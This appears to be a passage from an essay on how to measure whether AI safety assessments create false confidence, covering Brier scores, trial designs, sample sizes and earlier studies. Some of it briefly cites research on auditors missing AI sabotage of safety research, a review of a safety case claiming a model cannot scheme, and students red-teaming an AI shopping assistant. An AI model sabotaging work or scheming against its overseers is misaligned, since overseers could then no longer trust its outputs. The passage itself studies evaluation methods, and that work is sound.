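False confidence is a kind of belief, so the most relevant outcome is what decision-makers believe. Researchers can ask buyers, regulators or board members how likely a system is to have a specified fault, before and after they read an assessment. Researchers who know which systems are faulty can then score the answers.

Measuring false confidence requires testing people's judgement as well as asking how confident they feel. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a class on deciding whether to install add-ons for AI agents. Eleven students rated their confidence in applying an audit method at 2.7 out of 5 before the class and 4.2 after it. The teachers rightly treat this as self-reported confidence, not measured learning, because if the students' judgement improved less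 than their confidence did, the class created false confidence.

Someone can be well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, without being able to tell systems apart. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 systems were faulty, so someone who gave every system a 20% chance of being faulty would be perfectly calibrated, even if they knew nothing about any particular system.

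The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell systems apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth:

(1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability that system *i* has the fault, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 2% scores 0.96 if the system is faulty and 0.0004 if it is sound, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

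*ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes that people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. Participants therefore gain nothing by understating their confidence.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) sets out a standard way to split the score:

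Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so it is zero for someone who is perfectly calibrated. Resolution is higher when the systems that people rate as risky are faulty more often than those they rate as safe. Uncertainty depends only on how common faults are, and is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the example.

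The table applies this to the weak and stricter assessments of the 100 systems, on the assumption that buyers correctly estimate the chance that a system that failed has a fault. That chance is 33% after the weak assessment and 67% after the stricter one.

| What buyers see and say | Calibration | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assessment, and they say 20% about every system | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
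| No assessment, and they say 50% about every system | 0.090 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Weak assessment, and they say 2% after a pass | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.187 |
| Weak assessment, and they say 19% after a pass | 0 | 0.001 | 0.159 |
| Stricter assessment, and they say 2% after a pass | 0.001 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| Stricter assessment, and they say 5% after a pass | 0 | 0.069 | 0.091 |

Buyers who trust the weak assessment score worse than they did before reading it. An honest disclaimer corrects their calibration but leaves their score almost the same as with no assessment. The stricter assessment improves the score mainly by raising resolution, which a disclaimer cannot do.

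Poor resolution may be common. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors gave faulty research records a median 54% chance of being faulty, and sound records 40%.

A procedure does not succeed if it only makes buyers more pessimistic about every system. Buyers who say 50% about every system no longer have false confidence on average, but their Brier score worsens from 0.160 to 0.250. Researchers who reported only the fall in confidence would mistake this for an improvement. They should therefore report separately how often buyers are too confident in faulty systems and too doubtful about sound ones. Before the study, they should also state how much extra doubt about sound systems they would accept.

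The Brier score is a poor guide to very rare harms. Suppose one system in 1,000 has a catastrophic fault. Someone who puts the chance at zero for every system scores 0.001000, and someone who correctly puts it at 0.1% scores 0.000999. No realistic study could detect that difference in scores, although the difference between zero and 0.1% might matter enormously to a regulator. For such harms, researchers have to examine the evidence and argument behind the belief.

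Published test results rarely include a probability that could be scored for accuracy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use pass-fail proportions as their main or only measure, and that these benchmarks typically report no confidence intervals. A model that refuses 98% of harmful prompts does not have a 98% chance of being safe, so researchers have to ask readers what they conclude from the results.

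*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that outsiders may find it hard to trust a developer's subjective probabilities. It proposes a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of combining expert estimates, in which language models replace the human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models might give the same overconfident figure every time. Their estimates need scoring too, just as *CUAAudit* (2026) scores those of AI models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer.

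### Faults found, decisions changed and incidents after release

Counting the faults that evaluators find before release is easier than collecting people's beliefs, but the count is harder to interpret. Evaluators who find 12 faults in a bad system may have done worse work than evaluators who find 3 in a good one. Researchers who know how many faults there were can calculate sensitivity, the share of those faults that evaluators found, and they should also count false alarms. Finding more faults may not reduce false confidence if the people who rely on the report never hear about them.

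Decisions are closer to what the public cares about, but a changed decision is not always a better one. Suppose 100 buyers consider a faulty system, another 100 consider a sound one, and 70 in each group intend to buy. After an informative report, 40 still want the faulty system and 60 still want the sound one, so the report has prevented 30 bad purchases and 10 good ones. A frightening report that reduces both groups to 40 also prevents 30 bad purchases, but it prevents 30 good ones too. A researcher who counted only bad purchases would rate the two reports equally.

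Incidents after release matter most to the people harmed, but they are the hardest outcome to link to a procedure. They depend on how many people use the system, what they use it for and what other safeguards are in place. They also come too late to help with the decision to release.

### Study designs and the bias each one leaves

| Design | What researchers compare | Main bias that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
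| Randomised assessors, known faults | People who use different procedures on the same dossiers | Dossiers and planted faults may be unlike real ones |
| Randomised live evaluations | Real systems assigned to procedures by lot | Most faults stay unknown, and evaluators may mix the procedures |
| Staggered adoption | Teams that have started with teams still waiting | Teams may share what they learn, and there may be few of them |
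| New law | Changes where the law applies with changes elsewhere | Something else may have changed in one of the places |
| Blind re-evaluation | First verdicts with those of a second team | Both teams may miss the same faults |

A randomised experiment with known faults gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect. Each assessor is randomly assigned a procedure and gets a set of dossiers with test records and perhaps access to the model. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) provides a template from software engineering. The study compared people using a written review method with a control group, using requirements that contained 14 planted defects. Three independent researchers checked beforehand that the defects were representative.

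The same researchers discarded participants who found fewer than two defects, assuming that they lacked interest. But some of them may have tried hard with a method that didn't work for them. If one method produces more of these participants than another, discarding them makes that method look better than it is. A trial of an AI procedure should analyze all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to.

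*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which machine-learning researchers look for planted errors in an AI-written paper, some of them with the help of an AI audit agent. The designers removed errors that would have been almost impossible to find in the time available, so the detection rate applies only to the errors that remained.

The people who assess an AI system are usually not the people who rely on the assessment, so the experiment should have two stages. Assessors would write reports on the dossiers, and decision-makers would then read the reports and state their probabilities. Half the assessors' dossiers could be faulty, to use their time efficiently. Decision-makers need a more realistic mix, because people who know that half the systems are faulty should be more suspicious than usual. A pass from the stricter assessment leaves an 18% chance of a fault if half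 of all systems are faulty, but only 5% if a fifth are. Reading a report takes much less time than writing one, so decision-makers can read reports on many sound systems.

A testing institute could compare two procedures in a realistic setting by randomly assigning one to each new system it evaluates. But evaluators who use both procedures may carry habits from one to the other. The institute could instead randomly assign each team a single procedure, though it would then have far fewer independent units to compare. Contracts can also restrict testing. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for pilots and randomised trials of AI in real use. They describe a law school that nearly accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI platform, before last-minute negotiations removed the restriction.

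An organisation that plans to introduce a procedure everywhere can introduce it to teams in random order, as in the Norwegian trial of the surgical checklist. AI models change within months, so researchers should compare teams on the same date, some that have adopted the procedure and some still waiting for it.

Scientific journals could test a procedure by adopting, in random order, the 13-item reporting checklist that *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes for papers that test language models. The paper's preregistered audit estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and researchers could see whether the checklist lowered that share. A fall would show that authors were writing more carefully, but researchers would still have to ask readers what they believed to find out whether false confidence had fallen too.

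Researchers can estimate a new law's effect by comparing places with and without it, even if nobody planned the comparison in advance. Suppose a city starts to require audits of hiring tools, and the number of serious faults per 100 tools falls from 10 to 6. In neighbouring cities without the law, it falls from 9 to 8. If the city would have seen the same fall as its neighbours without the law, the law reduced faults by 3 per 100 tools rather than 4. That assumption fails if, for example, a large supplier withdraws its worst tool from the city for commercial reasons.

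Blind re-evaluation is useful alongside any of the other designs. A second team examines a random sample of systems without knowing the first verdict or which procedure produced it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers re-examined a developer's argument that its model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative. They found unresolved doubts, poorly defined terms and an incomplete main claim. A second review can reveal such problems, but these reviewers worked from the developer's own argument. A blind team given only the system and the claim is less likely to adopt the first team's assumptions.

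### How many systems a study needs

The sample sizes below assume 80% power and 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. To compare a rate *p*₁ under the old procedure with *p*₂ under the new one, each arm of the study needs about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates.

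| Improvement to detect | Needed in each arm |
| --- | --- |
| False passes fall from 20% to 10% of faulty systems | 199 faulty systems |
| The same, in a market where a fifth of systems are faulty | About 1,000 systems |
| Faulty share of passed systems falls from 10% to 5% | About 435 passed systems, fully re-examined |
| Share of systems with an incident falls from 1% to 0.5% | About 4,700 systems |
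| Share of systems with an incident falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | About 47,000 systems |

The re-examination figure assumes that the second team finds every fault. If it finds 80% of them, researchers will measure a fall from 8% to 4% and need about 550 passed systems in each arm.

These numbers rule out incident-based trials for the most capable models, because only a few companies make them. Such trials might be possible for hiring tools or customer-service agents, which thousands of companies use. But many of those products are built on the same few models, so their incidents are not independent and the study would have to be larger.

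Small studies can reliably detect only large improvements. About ten faulty systems in each arm would be enough to distinguish the weak assessment, which passes 90% of faulty systems, from the stricter one, which passes 20%. But a trial with 50 faulty systems in each arm has only about a 29% chance of detecting a fall in the false-pass rate from 20% to 10%. A small trial that finds no significant difference therefore does not show that the new procedure is useless.

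Planted faults make a study of false passes feasible. Without them, researchers would need about 2,000 systems across both arms and would have to identify the roughly 400 faulty ones, which is the task evaluators find difficult. Researchers who plant the faults know what they are from the start and can give the same dossiers to many assessors.

Reusing assessors and dossiers increases the number of judgements a study needs, because one assessor's judgements tend to resemble one another. Suppose each assessor judges five faulty dossiers and the correlation between those judgements is 0.1. The correction for similar prompts applies here too, so the study needs 199 × 1.4, or about 279, judgements of faulty dossiers in each arm. That means 56 assessors per arm, or 112 in total. If each also judges five sound dossiers, and each dossier takes three hours, the study needs about 3,400 hours of work.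 This is a large expense for a university team but a small one for a government that plans to require the procedure nationwide.

The sound dossiers show whether the new procedure simply fails more systems. If true specificity is 90% under both procedures, a one-sided test in this study would have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of about 7.5 percentage points. Ruling out a smaller fall would require more sound dossiers.

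The number of different dossiers also matters. If all 112 people judge the same ten, the study may provide convincing evidence that a procedure helps with those ten but little evidence that it helps with others. Researchers could prepare 100 dossiers and give each assessor within an arm a different selection, using the same selections in both arms.

### How incident counts and early adopters mislead

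A better procedure can make a company's record look worse. Suppose an assistant causes 10 harmful incidents a month and the company notices 40% of them, so it records 4. It then adopts a procedure that reduces the true number to 6 and improves monitoring, so the company notices 90%. It now records an average of 5.4 a month. Harmful incidents have fallen by 40%, but someone who reads only the incident log will think they have risen.

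Graydon and Holloway describe a related problem with software defects. One company may record every defect, while another records only those that remain after early testing, so their totals are not comparable. Researchers can reduce the problem by having one outside team monitor both groups in the same way, for example by reading a random sample of conversations from each. They could also count harms that are recorded independently of the procedure, such as poisonings in hospital records, though these will be much rarer.

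Companies that adopt a procedure voluntarily are probably more careful than the rest. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have faults in 1% of their systems, while the other half are careless and have faults in 5%. If 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones adopt a procedure that does nothing, adopters will have faults in 1.8% of their systems and other companies in 4.2%, so the procedure will appear to cut faults by more than half. Adjusting for company size or industry won't remove this difference, but randomly assigning companies to use the procedure will, apart from chance differences between the groups.

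The Hawthorne effect can also mislead, since assessors who know they are in a trial may follow every step of a procedure they would skim on a busy day. Watching both groups equally helps, but it isn't enough if the new procedure depends more on careful use than the old one. Researchers could hide part of the trial among ordinary work, as the Houston forensic laboratory did with its test cases, and check the records again a year later. If assessors have stopped running the slower tests by then, the original result overstates the procedure's lasting benefit.

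### What studies of AI procedures have tested

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that researchers had focused on whether responsible AI tools are usable, and not on whether they change how people develop AI or the outcomes. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, cite a review in which about two-thirds of such tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

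Kim and colleagues designed an assurance procedure in which an outside assessor interviews everyone from executives to users, grades each stage of the system's development and writes a report. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool that was no longer in use and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help that was still in testing. They also interviewed six experts, who mostly thought the procedure was sound.

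The trial runs uncovered problems. One interviewee said that the company had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. A user of the housing tool wanted to know its effects on people but had no way to find out. However, nobody tried another method on the same two systems, so a few ordinary conversations might have revealed the same problems. Members of the research team carried out the assessments themselves and revised the procedure after the first one. They did not collect data on how well either system performed.

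The researchers acknowledge these limits and say a proper test of effectiveness would require a randomised study over several years. Recruiting companies may be difficult, since one of their experts could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

Yorke's study of public services also proposes a remedy but, as Yorke states, does not test whether it works. The remedy is a short assurance record that lists, among other things, the intended use, the exact setup, any cases left out, and the properties that nobody tested. The experiment shows why such a record is needed. Keeping only the questions on which all eight setups agreed raised one setup's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels, and an official who saw only the higher figure could easily trust the system too much.

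Existing data would make such a test fairly easy to run. Researchers could show officials the topic totals from one setup, with or without the record, and ask for the probability that one topic really came up more often than another. The human labels would provide the correct answers, and 21 topics give 210 pairs, although the pairs overlap. If the record helps, officials who see it should have better Brier scores than those who don't. If it only makes them more doubtful about every pair, it has made them more cautious without helping them judge which results to trust.

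In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison. Seventy-one students tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. The help came from AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half the students had help first, so practice should not explain the difference. The average share of attempts that succeeded was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it, but 35 students found no failures in either session.

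This is good evidence that the help made these beginners more productive. It doesn't show what share of the assistant's faults they found, because nobody had planted any or knew how many there were. The students often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change, which could create new false confidence if the agents are wrong. Park and colleagues interviewed four professionals about the results, but did not measure whether the reports made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

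*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring false confidence. In the study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two AI models for a task, such as writing subtitles, and rated their confidence in their ability to choose well. They then read about the models' risks and could change their choice before rating their confidence again. Each person did this once with the risk sections of the models' ordinary documentation and once with a more structured, software-generated report. Confidence fell among the developers and the media professionals.

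That fall may or may not be an improvement. Rao and colleagues chose pairs of models with similar strengths and risks, so there was no right answer against which to score confidence. Participants also read about a real AI failure before giving their second rating. This happened with both kinds of document, so only a difference between the two can be attributed to the structured report. A follow-up could include some pairs in which one model has a confirmed serious fault and others in which both models are sound. Participants would state the probability that each model has the fault, which would show whether the report made them doubt the right models.
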